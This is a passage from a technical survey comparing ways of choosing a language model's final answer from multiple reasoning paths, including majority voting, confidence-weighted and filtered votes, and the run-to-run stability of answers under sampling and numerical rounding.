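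RPC also needed fewer paths than the vote. With the larger InternLM model, it matched the vote's best result with 32 paths instead of 64 on MATH, and with 32 instead of 112 on MathOdyssey. Adding up probabilities without pruning saved paths on MATH but not on MathOdyssey or OlympiadBench. On AIME, its reported result with half the paths was 9.0%, below the vote's 9.4%. Most of RPC's advantage therefore seems to come from pruning.

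### A smaller error can come with a wrong answer

The proof that voting has a lower model error than path probability assumes an idealised case with unlimited paths, where every wrong path ends in a different answer. It also sums squared errors over answers for voting but over individual paths for path probability. If two paths lead to the correct answer, voting has one error term for them and path probability has two.

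The result can reverse when wrong paths agree. Suppose one path with probability 0.30 leads to the correct answer, two paths with probability 0.25 each lead to the same wrong answer, and a fourth with probability 0.20 leads to a different wrong answer. The vote tends toward the shared wrong answer, even though the most probable path is correct. The model error is 0.78 for the vote and about 0.66 for path probability.

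Squared error also doesn't determine which answer a rule returns. If the correct answer has 34% of the probability and two wrong answers have 33% each, a vote over enough paths returns the correct one, and the total squared error is about 0.65. If the correct answer has 45% and a single wrong answer has 55%, the vote returns the wrong one, even though the total squared error is lower, at about 0.61.

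Voting can settle on an answer with far fewer paths than it needs to estimate that answer's probability precisely. In the earlier example, with two possible answers and paths that are right 60% of the time, going from 101 to 201 paths halves the estimation error of the vote but cuts the chance of returning the wrong answer from about 2% to about 0.2%. The slow decline in estimation error therefore overstates voting's disadvantage.

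### Why the 2022 sum did poorly

RPC adds up path probabilities. One of the rules in the 2022 comparison also did this, and it did far worse than a vote on GSM8K. One reason is that a path that is twice as probable is already sampled twice as often, so weighting it by its probability counts the same advantage again. Suppose one path with a probability of 0.40 leads to A and four paths with a probability of 0.15 each lead to B. On average, each draw adds 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 to A's total and 4 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.09 to B's, so the rule favors A even though B is the more probable answer.

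Counting each distinct path only once, as RPC's formula does, corrects this after every important path has appeared. But when solutions are long, almost every path is new, so removing repeats changes little and can't by itself explain RPC's results.

Another explanation, suggested by the published figures, is that the experiments used the typical probability per token instead of the probability of the whole text. On AIME, the InternLM model's top path was right 6% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 89 points on average. Its confidence must therefore have averaged about 95%. The same calculation gives 94% to 96% on the other three tests. A 200-token solution can have a 95% probability as a whole only if its tokens have a typical probability of 0.9997, whereas 0.95 per token is unremarkable. A diagram in the earlier version of the paper also shows separate paths whose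 probabilities add up to 340%, which is impossible for whole texts.

If this is right, RPC's sum resembles the length-normalised sum from 2022, which was almost exactly as accurate as the vote. That would explain why adding probabilities without pruning helped so little. The exponential rate in the theory would also not describe the tested method, because summing typical per-token probabilities does not give the probability of an answer. RPC would then be close to a vote among the paths with higher per-token probabilities, and its gains would be evidence for confidence filtering.

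## How the rules compare on arithmetic and question-answering tests

The clearest comparisons apply two rules to the same paths, because any difference in accuracy must then come from the rule. Wang and Zhou compared two rules this way on GSM8K, using the ten paths they drew by branching at the first token. One rule returned the answer of the path with the highest answer margin. The other added up the margins of the paths that reached each answer and returned the answer with the largest total.

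| Prompt | Model | Highest margin | Weighted sum | Gap in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Mistral-7B | 25.1% | 25.3% | 3 |
| Question only | PaLM-2 Large | 63.2% | 64.1% | 12 |
| With an instruction to reason | Mistral-7B | 40.2% | 48.4% | 108 |
| With an instruction to reason | PaLM-2 Large | 78.6% | 87.0% | 111 |

The last column assumes a test of 1,320 questions, the number that *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives for GSM8K.

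The first two gaps could be noise. Both rules chose among the same paths, so the gap depends only on the questions that exactly one rule got right. If the rules were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that was right, and with n such questions the lead would typically be about √n. A lead of 12 is twice that size if n was 36, and weaker evidence if n was larger. A lead of three is unconvincing for any n. The gaps with the instruction are much too large to be noise. Even if exactly one rule had been right on each of the 1,320 questions, chance would typically produce a lead of about 36, a third of the actual leads.

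The sum may help only with the instruction because more paths then contain reasoning. Without the instruction, most paths give an answer at once and have small margins. In the problem about the 16 glasses, the one printed path with reasoning has a larger margin than the others combined, so both rules return its answer. With the instruction, most paths probably work through the problem and end with margins close to 1. Suppose six paths score between 0.90 and 0.99, four of them agree on the right answer, and one of the other two has the top score. Choosing the highest margin then gives a wrong answer, but summing the margins works almost like a vote and gives the right one.

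This is an interpretation, though the scores fit it. With the instruction, choosing by margin raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy only 3.5 points above greedy decoding, while the sum raised it 11.9 points. Counting the paths with written reasoning in each condition would test it directly.

The plain majority vote with the instruction, which used ten sampled paths instead of the branched ones, scored 39.4% with Mistral-7B and 85.3% with PaLM-2 Large. With PaLM-2 Large, the vote beat choosing the path with the highest margin by 6.7 points, or 88 questions. With Mistral-7B, the two rules were only about 11 questions apart. The weighted sum beat both rules with both models. The comparison didn't include an unweighted vote over the branched paths, so it is unclear how much of the sum's lead came from the margins and how much from the way the paths were drawn.

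### What voting adds to a single answer

The best-known early results for voting come from Wang, Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 compared a vote over forty sampled paths with a single greedy path. With PaLM-540B, voting raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.3 on StrategyQA and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA.

Voting improved accuracy by 7.6 points on SVAMP but only slightly on CommonsenseQA. The model's greedy accuracy was 79.0% on both, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference. One likely cause is that multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, so mistaken paths often agree. That can't be the whole explanation, because StrategyQA has only two possible answers and still gained more than CommonsenseQA. Another possible cause is that a question about everyday knowledge may depend on a single fact, and if the model has that fact wrong, most of its paths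 will repeat the error.

Voting still helps newer models on harder tests. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the average accuracy of one sampled path with the accuracy of a vote over 512 paths. For DeepSeek-8B, a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, voting raised accuracy from 58.1% to 69.6% on the 2025 HMMT and from 62.8% to 72.5% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it raised accuracy on the HMMT from 78.9% to 92.9%.

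### Short answers and free text

Most voting experiments use questions with short, fixed answers. Luo and colleagues' GCoT-decoding, which groups answers by meaning and adds up their scores, also handles free-text answers. They compared it with greedy decoding, a majority vote over sampled paths, and Wang and Zhou's weighted sum over branched paths.

The table shows some of the results, including several where GCoT-decoding lost. In BARQA, the model works out what a word such as "they" refers to, and in Auto Categorization, it works out what the things in a list have in common. For the last four rows, the score is the percentage of responses that contain the reference answer.

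| Test | Model | Greedy | Sampled vote | Wang and Zhou's sum | GCoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | 10.5 | 16.3 | 21.9 | 18.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 28.5 | 36.3 | 41.7 |
| MultiArith | Gemma-7B | 18.7 | 22.9 | 43.8 | 22.8 |
| MultiArith | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 46.9 | 72.3 | 74.3 |
| Sports Understanding | Gemma-7B | 61.2 | 63.9 | 68.4 | 65.2 |
| SQuAD | Gemma-7B | 42.8 | 36.7 | 25.7 | 54.6 |
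| SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 43.2 | 40.9 | 67.2 |
| BARQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 44.4 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 38.9 |
| Auto Categorization | Gemma-7B | 16.8 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 24.6 |

On the tests with fixed answers, GCoT-decoding beat Wang and Zhou's sum in four of the nine combinations of model and test, including all three with Llama-3.1-8B. Its worst loss was 21 points, with Gemma-7B on MultiArith. Part of that loss probably comes from reading the answer after the added phrase "So the answer is", which also hurt Wang and Zhou's method. GCoT-decoding beat the sampled vote in seven of the nine combinations and lost the other two by less than a point.

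GCoT-decoding, which pools answers by meaning, scored higher than the vote and Wang and Zhou's sum on every free-text test. Those two methods count differently worded answers separately, and they often scored lower on these tests than a single greedy answer. GCoT-decoding didn't always beat greedy decoding either. On BARQA, Qwen2.5-14B scored 5.5 points lower with GCoT-decoding than with greedy decoding.

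In another comparison that applied both rules to the same paths, Luo and colleagues tested returning the single highest-scoring path instead of grouping. This lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 6.5 points for Gemma-7B and 5.2 for Mistral-7B, or about 86 and 69 questions. For Gemma-7B, grouping had a similar advantage when they calculated the scores from raw logits (19.0% against 12.5%) or from entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the tokens (18.3% against 12.8%).

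This seems to conflict with Wang and Zhou's result for Mistral-7B, where pooling made almost no difference without an instruction. The difference may come from the scoring. Wang and Zhou took their margins from the answer in the path itself, while GCoT-decoding takes them from the text after the added phrase, where even a guess can score high. When the score is less reliable, the top-scoring path is a worse choice, and pooling the paths helps more.

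On SQuAD, pooling had a larger apparent advantage: 12.7 points for Gemma-7B and 16.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The single highest-scoring path did worse than greedy decoding with both models. However, part of pooling's advantage comes from returning the first answer in the winning group instead of the most confident one. Choosing a group accounts for only about half of the advantage for Gemma-7B and about 60% for Llama-3.1-8B.

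### Ranking the paths before they vote

The remaining methods combine confidence with voting. Kang and colleagues adapted the Borda count, an election method in which voters rank the candidates and a higher rank earns more points. Their version ranks the N paths by self-certainty and gives the path at rank r

votes = (N − r + 1)^p

The exponent p sets how much the ranking matters. At p = 0 every path has one vote, which gives a majority vote. As p grows, the top-ranked path eventually outweighs all the others.

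In the baker's problem, the four paths, from most to least confident, answer 19, 14, 14 and 38. At p = 1 they get 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so 14 beats 19 by five votes to four. At p = 2 they get 16, 9, 4 and 1 votes, so 19 beats 14 by 16 to 13. Only the order of the confidence scores matters, so their range and the gaps between them don't affect the result.

Kang and colleagues tested these rules on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 sampled paths per question, except on LiveBench-Math, where they sampled 32. In CRUXEval, the model predicts the output of short Python programs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

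| Rule | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval | LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path with a usable answer | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 17.7 |
| Most self-certain path | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 | 22.0 |
| Majority vote | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 | 26.3 |
| Borda vote, p = 1.2 | 91.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 | 26.7 |

The most self-certain path was more accurate than an arbitrary one on every test, but always less accurate than the vote. On MATH, its gain was about half as large as the vote's. The Borda vote's lead over the ordinary vote was much smaller, at 0.7 points on MATH (35 of the test's 5,000 questions) and none on GSM8K.

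The exponent p also needs tuning. The best value on MATH rose from about 0.5 with eight paths to 1.2 with 64. At p = 2, accuracy with 64 paths fell to 60.0%, below that of the ordinary vote. Kang and colleagues found these values using results on the test itself, so a user who has to choose p in advance may gain less.

Adding up the self-certainty scores directly gave 63.5% on MATH, almost the same as counting. Averaging the scores within each answer gave 46.9% with eight paths and 32.9% with 64. Averaging failed in the same way in the 2022 comparison on PaLM-540B.

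The pattern was similar for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on medium-difficulty MATH problems. With 64 paths, the most self-certain path was right 84.1% of the time, the vote 87.6% and the best Borda setting 88.1%. The difference between the last two is less than half a point and comes from a single run. With four paths and p = 2, the Borda vote and the most self-certain path both scored 83.3%. They must always agree in this setting, because the top path gets 16 votes and the other three get 14 in total.

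Confidence is more useful where voting isn't possible. When a model writes programs, nearly every output is different, so voting is no better than picking one at random. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty score beat greedy decoding for both models that Kang and colleagues tried, and the results improved as they generated more programs.

### Asking the model to judge each path

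Taubenfeld and colleagues call their method Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency. It is a weighted sum, but it first stretches or compresses the differences between the scores. If path i has a confidence of c_i, then

weight of path i = e^(c_i/T) / the sum of e^(c_j/T) over all paths j

This is the softmax formula with a temperature T, applied to paths instead of tokens. At a very high T, all weights are nearly equal and the method becomes a majority vote. As T approaches zero, the most confident path gets almost all the weight. If two paths have scores of 0.90 and 0.85, the first counts 1.05 times as much as the second at T = 1, but about 12 times as much at T = 0.02.

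Several ways of scoring a path were tested. One was the path's length-normalised probability. Another was verbal confidence, in which the model rated its own response, either as 0 or 1 or on a scale up to 100. The most successful was P(True), which used the probability the model gave to "1" when asked for a rating of 0 or 1. The extra question took about 20 tokens, while a path typically has hundreds.

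The tests covered nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on GSM8K, MATH and two broader sets of questions. The table shows averages over all models and tests, using ten paths. The second column gives the number of paths an ordinary vote needed for the same accuracy.

| Source of confidence | Paths the vote needed | Relative gain in accuracy | Correct path scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
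| Rating of 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Rating up to 100 | 14.4 | 0.4% | 56.1% |
| Length-normalised probability | 14.6 | 0.8% | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 1.1% | 62.3% |

The gain in accuracy was small, although the saving in paths sounds large. A relative gain of 1.1% raises an accuracy of 80% to about 80.9%. An ordinary vote improves so slowly after the first ten paths that it needs many more to make up even that difference.

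The last column compares correct and wrong responses to the same question, much like the AUROC within questions. The four methods rank in the same order on this measure as on accuracy gain, but in a different order on calibration. The rating of 0 or 1 had the smallest calibration error after a standard adjustment, yet it was the least useful for voting, because a score can be well calibrated just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

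Weighting paths by length-normalised probability made almost no difference for PaLM-540B in 2022. The scores are still close together in newer models, but Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a suitable T makes better use of the small differences. Without this step, P(True) weights saved 32% of the paths instead of 46%. Unlike a majority vote, however, this method requires some questions with known answers, which are used to choose T. Taubenfeld and colleagues used a tenth of their data for this and set T separately for each model and type of score.

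There is some evidence that P(True) reflects the quality of the reasoning. Two doctoral students read 90 responses without knowing the scores or the correct answers and noted signs of poor reasoning, such as missing calculations. They found such signs in 67% of the responses that had low confidence compared with others for the same question, and in 33% of those that had high confidence.

### Discarding the least confident paths

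DeepConf, the method from Fu and colleagues, removes weak paths before the vote. It builds on the shortened version of self-certainty, but an average over a whole path can hide a short stretch in which the reasoning breaks down. For example, a path of 20,000 tokens with a confidence of 9 for one stretch of 2,000 tokens and 15 everywhere else still has an average of 14.4.

To find such stretches, DeepConf averages confidence over a sliding window, usually 2,048 tokens long. In the example, the lowest window would score about 9. A path's overall score can be the score of its lowest window or the average of its lowest 10% of windows. It can also be the tail confidence, which is the average over the last 2,048 tokens, where the model reaches its conclusion. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence often drops when the model repeatedly writes words like "wait" and "however".

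The method then keeps either the top 10% or the top 90% of the paths by score, or about 51 or 461 out of 512. It chooses the final answer by a vote over the answers from these paths, weighted by score. Keeping 10% moves the method closer to trusting only the most confident path, though many paths still count toward the answer.

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 paths per problem, drew 64 samples of 512 paths from them, and averaged the accuracy over the samples. The table shows some results for tail confidence, in percent, and the average over all 23 combinations of model and test.

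| Model and test | Vote | All paths, weighted | Top 90%, weighted | Top 10%, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 75.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
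| Average of 23 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |

Weighting each path's vote by its average confidence alone gave an overall accuracy of 83.0%, the same as an unweighted vote. As with length-normalised probability, the scores of different paths are too similar for the weights to matter much. Nearly all of the gain came from discarding 90% of the paths. This fits the results for RPC, the hybrid method discussed earlier, whose advantage seemed to come mostly from pruning.

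Strong filtering can also lower accuracy. In a separate set of 20 comparisons that scored each path by its least confident window, keeping the top 10% improved on the vote in 12 and did worse in eight. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 9.4, with an average gain of 1.2. Keeping 90% never changed the result by more than 0.8 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions on which the model is confidently wrong, where the filter removes paths with the right answer and leaves the wrong ones in the majority.

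The tests are also small. HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so DeepSeek-8B's gain of 14.3 points amounts to about four problems and GPT-OSS-120B's loss of 4.0 points to about one. Averaging over 64 draws reduces the noise from sampling, but it doesn't show how the method would do on 30 different problems. Where confidence is measured also matters. Keeping the 10% of paths with the highest confidence in their first tenth lowered the overall average to 81.9%, probably because models spend the opening restating the problem and planning.

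DeepConf can also save computation by stopping low-confidence paths early. For each question, the model first completes 16 paths, and DeepConf sets a threshold based on the least confident window in each. To keep the top 10%, it uses the best one or two of these paths to set the threshold. It then abandons any later path as soon as the confidence of the current window falls below the threshold. It stops generating paths when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight, or when it reaches the limit of 512 paths.

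With the strict threshold, the method used 43% to 84% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 full paths, usually with similar or better accuracy. The largest loss in accuracy was 4.4 points, for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Measuring confidence within paths accounts for only part of the reduction in tokens. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, abandoning low-confidence paths reduced tokens from 200 million to 140 million, and stopping at 95% agreement reduced them further to 66 million. A majority vote can also stop once its winner is clear, so comparing the method with a vote that always draws 512 paths overstates the benefit of the confidence scores.

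### A retest with 128 paths

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of filtering with fewer paths and a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They drew 128 paths per question and used 300 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so one question changes a score by a third of a percentage point. They also trained and tested NeuralConf, a small neural network that uses a path's sequence of token confidences to predict whether the path is correct.

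| Rule | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Tail confidence, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Tail confidence, top 10% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Lowest 10% of windows, top 10% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| NeuralConf weights, all paths | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

Keeping 90% of the paths by tail confidence changed the number of correct answers by at most one per test. Keeping 10% lowered accuracy on all three tests. On MMLU, it led to 21 fewer correct answers with tail confidence and 25 fewer with the other score.

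Liu and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of paths is responsible, since a tenth of 128 is only about 13. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the model and questions also differed from those in the original experiments. The filter may suit this model less well, especially on multiple-choice questions with tempting wrong options. On easier questions, many paths may also be shorter than 2,048 tokens, so their tail confidence would be the average over the whole path.

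NeuralConf answered the most questions correctly on each test, but it beat the vote by only about two questions on GSM8K and MMLU and one on MATH. It also needed training on several hundred questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues found that it separated right from wrong paths much better than the simpler scores did, so a better score for single paths doesn't necessarily change many final answers. If most paths already agree on the right answer, weighting them can't improve the result.

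### Checking whether an answer comes back

Votes can also be weighted without using token probabilities. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off each path after three quarters of its tokens and had the model write the ending again. If the new ending reaches the same answer, that answer gets a full vote from the pair. If the two endings disagree, each answer gets a reduced vote of a half, a quarter or an eighth, depending on the setting. The rewritten endings can therefore add answers that none of the original paths contained.

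The method works because models repeat correct answers more often than wrong ones. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated a correct answer 66.0% of the time and a wrong one 22.3% of the time. All five models repeated correct answers more often on all four tests, though the gap varied. On the same science test, Nemotron2-9B, a small Nvidia model, repeated a correct answer 45.0% of the time and a wrong one 37.5% of the time.

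A simple case shows how this can reverse a vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right on a share π of its paths. Pairs that disagree give both answers the same reduced vote, so they cancel out. The correct answer then wins over many paths if

π × (rate at which correct answers repeat) > (1 − π) × (rate at which wrong answers repeat)

With GPT-OSS-120B's rates, this holds when π is above 25%, whereas a majority vote requires π above 50%. With Nemotron2-9B's rates, the threshold is 45%, only slightly lower than for a majority vote. Real questions are less favorable than these thresholds suggest, because the rates are averages over many questions. When the model strongly favors one wrong answer, a new ending will probably lead back to it.

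Iwase and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well each score separated correct from wrong paths for the same question. Their method had the highest AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and test, usually about 0.7. The performance of the token-based scores varied widely between models. For GPT-OSS-120B, tail confidence reached 0.73 on HMMT and 0.70 on AIME, slightly better than their method. For Ministral3-14B, a reasoning model from Mistral AI, tail confidence scored between 0.35 and 0.42 on every test, and self-certainty between 0.32 and 0.41. Values below 0.5 mean that the more confident path was usually the wrong one, so keeping only this model's most confident paths would tend to discard its correct answers.

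Rewriting the last quarter of a path adds about 25% to its tokens if the new ending is as long as the old one. Even with the new endings counted, the weighted vote typically matched the best accuracy of an ordinary vote with far fewer generated tokens. The median reduction was a factor of 4.6 and the largest was 21. The method changes the set of answers as well as their weights, so the reduction isn't due to the weighting alone. It also requires that the user can give the model part of its own reasoning and have it continue from there.

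### Same paths and different paths

The final table separates comparisons of rules on the same paths from comparisons where the system also generated the paths differently. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for SQuAD, where they are the share of responses containing the reference answer. Pooling scores higher in every same-path row that includes the most confident path. Elsewhere, though, the most confident path beat the vote on two mathematics tests in the RPC experiments with a reasoning model. The rows with different paths don't show which rule is better, because the vote used sampled paths and the other rules used branched ones.

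| Paths | Work | Model and test | Most confident path | Majority vote | Weighted or filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Wang and Zhou, question only | PaLM-2 Large, GSM8K | 63.2 | – | 64.1 |
| Same | Wang and Zhou, with instruction | PaLM-2 Large, GSM8K | 78.6 | – | 87.0 |
| Same | Luo and colleagues | Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 15.3 | – | 21.8 |
| Same | Luo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | 50.8 | – | 67.2 |
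| Same | Kang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Same | Kang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH (medium) | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Same | Fu and colleagues, top 10% | DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | – | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Same | Fu and colleagues, top 10% | GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | – | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Same | Liu and colleagues, top 10% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MMLU | – | 81.7 | 74.7 |
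| Different | Wang and Zhou, question only | PaLM-2 Large, GSM8K | 63.2 | 40.6 | 64.1 |
| Different | Wang and Zhou, with instruction | PaLM-2 Large, GSM8K | 78.6 | 85.3 | 87.0 |
| Different | Luo and colleagues | Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 15.3 | 17.2 | 21.8 |

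## Measuring how stable the returned answer is

Accuracy figures don't show whether a second run would return the same answers. This matters to anyone who asks a question twice. It also matters when comparing two rules for choosing an answer, because a lead smaller than the usual variation between runs is weak evidence that one rule is better. Researchers have measured accuracy far more often than stability, so parts of the comparison have to be calculated.

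### Three reasons an answer changes

An answer can change because the system draws new paths or because, even with greedy decoding, rounding errors slightly shift the logits. It can also change because someone alters something that ideally wouldn't matter, such as the temperature, the number of paths or the wording of the question.

A rule can return the same answer on every run and still be sensitive to the number of paths. With exact arithmetic, taking the highest answer margin among ten branched paths would return the same answer every time, and so would summing the margins, unlike a vote over ten sampled paths. But going from nine branches to ten can change the answer that either margin rule returns.

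### The flip rate

The flip rate of a procedure on a question is the chance that two independent runs return different answers. If the procedure returns answer a with probability r_a, both runs return a with probability r_a², so

flip rate = 1 − the sum of r_a² over all answers

Suppose a model's sampled paths reach one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The table shows how voting changes the flip rate.

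| Procedure | Chance of returning the more common answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled path | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Vote of 11 paths | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Vote of 41 paths | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Vote of 101 paths | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Voting stabilizes the answer slowly here because the two answers have similar shares. If the shares were 80% and 20%, a vote of 11 would lower the flip rate from 0.32 to 0.02.

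Under the most-confident-path rule, the flip rate depends on how the confidence scores relate to the answers. If they are unrelated, the rule in effect picks a path at random, and the flip rate stays at 0.48 whether there are 11 paths or 101. If the paths that reach one answer nearly always score higher, then as paths are added the rule soon returns that answer almost every time, even if it is the less common one.

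*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) uses a related measure, the chance that a new response differs from the model's most likely one. In the example this chance is 0.40, which is lower than the flip rate because each random response is compared with the most likely one instead of with another random response.

Many studies instead count the questions on which repeated runs ever disagree, and this count grows with the number of runs. A procedure that returns its usual answer 95% of the time has a flip rate of about 0.10, but a set of 20 runs has a 64% chance of including at least one different answer. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), which tests models on questions about venture-financing documents, counts unstable questions over 20 runs. Other studies use two or four runs, so their percentages aren't directly comparable to its percentages.

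### How many paths have to change

A problem about 16 eggs from a woman's ducks, in the appendix to Wang and Zhou's paper, shows how the rules differ when something disturbs a path. The correct answer is 18, and PaLM-2 Large's ten branched paths gave five different answers.

| Answer | Answer margins | Votes | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.994, 0.911, 0.584, 0.999 | 4 | 3.49 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 1 | 0.56 |
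| 10 | 0.424 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 14 | 0.095, 0.064, 0.083 | 3 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.162 | 1 | 0.16 |

All the rules return 18, but their answers are not equally stable. The most-confident-path rule would return a wrong answer if a single path changed to a wrong answer with a margin above 0.999, or above 0.994 if the changed path were the top one. This could happen, since the baker's problem has a path that is confident but wrong.

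Changing a single path cannot change the answer selected by the weighted sum. In the worst case, the path with a margin of 0.999 switches to 20 with the highest possible margin, 1. The total for 18 then falls to 2.49 and the total for 20 rises to 1.56, so 18 is still selected. Changing two paths can be enough to select 20. If the path with a margin of 0.994 also switched to 20 with a margin of 1, the totals would be 1.50 for 18 and 2.56 for 20.

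A plain vote is less stable than the sum on this question. If one path switched from 18 to 14, 14 would win by four votes to three. The sum avoids this because the three paths that answer 14 have tiny margins.

Another of Wang and Zhou's examples is much closer to a tie. In the problem about the apples, the correct answer is 8, and two of Mistral-7B's paths reach it, with margins of 0.956 and 0.931. Five paths answer 5, with margins of 0.227, 0.317, 0.211, 0.313 and 0.902. Summing the margins gives 1.970 for 5 and 1.887 for 8, so the wrong answer wins by 0.083, although the most confident path is right.

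Using nine branches instead of ten would reverse this result, because the path with a margin of 0.902 starts from the tenth most probable first token. Without that path, the total for 5 would drop to 1.068, and 8 would have the highest total. Another path spells out its answer as "Five", and the paper lists no margin for it. A program that matched "Five" with 5 could increase the wrong answer's lead.

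Wang and Zhou recommend the sum because it is less sensitive to small differences in the logits, and they write that it makes the results more stable. However, their evidence is a table of accuracies, and they don't report how often either rule's answer changed between runs. The ducks problem therefore illustrates their argument but doesn't test it.

### Why greedy decoding can give different texts

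Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that can store only multiples of 1/128 between 1 and 2. Take the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If the program adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

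Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how a change of setup can change the text a model generates. At one point, the model's next word could be "know" or "have". On one setup, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word, therefore chose "know" on the first setup and "have" on the second, and everything after that word could differ too.

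In that example, the gap between the two logits shrank by about 0.125. A shift of this size mostly affects small answer margins. If two tokens share nearly all the probability, it changes a margin of 0.956 by only about 0.005 but a margin of 0.3 by about 0.06. In the apples problem, a loss of 0.06 on two of the low-margin paths would be enough to change which answer has the largest sum, while the top path would keep its lead. On that question, rounding in the scores is therefore a greater risk to the summed result than to the top path, although Wang and Zhou expect the opposite in general.

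The order of additions changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together in batches. The software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, and batch size depends on how busy the server is. The same batch of requests always gives the same result, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them shared the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and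 Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a program for running language models.

### From different texts to different answers

The Feynman experiment counted texts, but different texts can give the same answer. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models greedily on 12 setups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 setups, in percentage points, for BF16 and for the more precise 32-bit format FP32.

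| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek reasoning models varied most. They write much longer texts, so they have more chances to reach a point where two tokens are almost equally likely. The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than three of its 30 problems. On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's outputs diverged in BF16, but its score varied by about one point. In FP32, only 2.2% of its outputs diverged.

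Commercial services can vary as well. *What the Window Does Not Contain* cites earlier measurements in which the accuracy of five hosted models differed by up to 15% between runs, even at temperature 0 with fixed random seeds.

Rounding matters less when a system samples many paths. Yuan and colleagues averaged accuracy over 16 sampled runs on AIME 2024 and compared this average across six setups. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation of the average across setups was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs it was 0.4 and 0.7, so the more precise format had the larger spread. Much of this variation probably came from the random draws. Rounding may change which paths a system draws, but it should barely change how often the model reaches each answer, and a vote depends on those frequencies.

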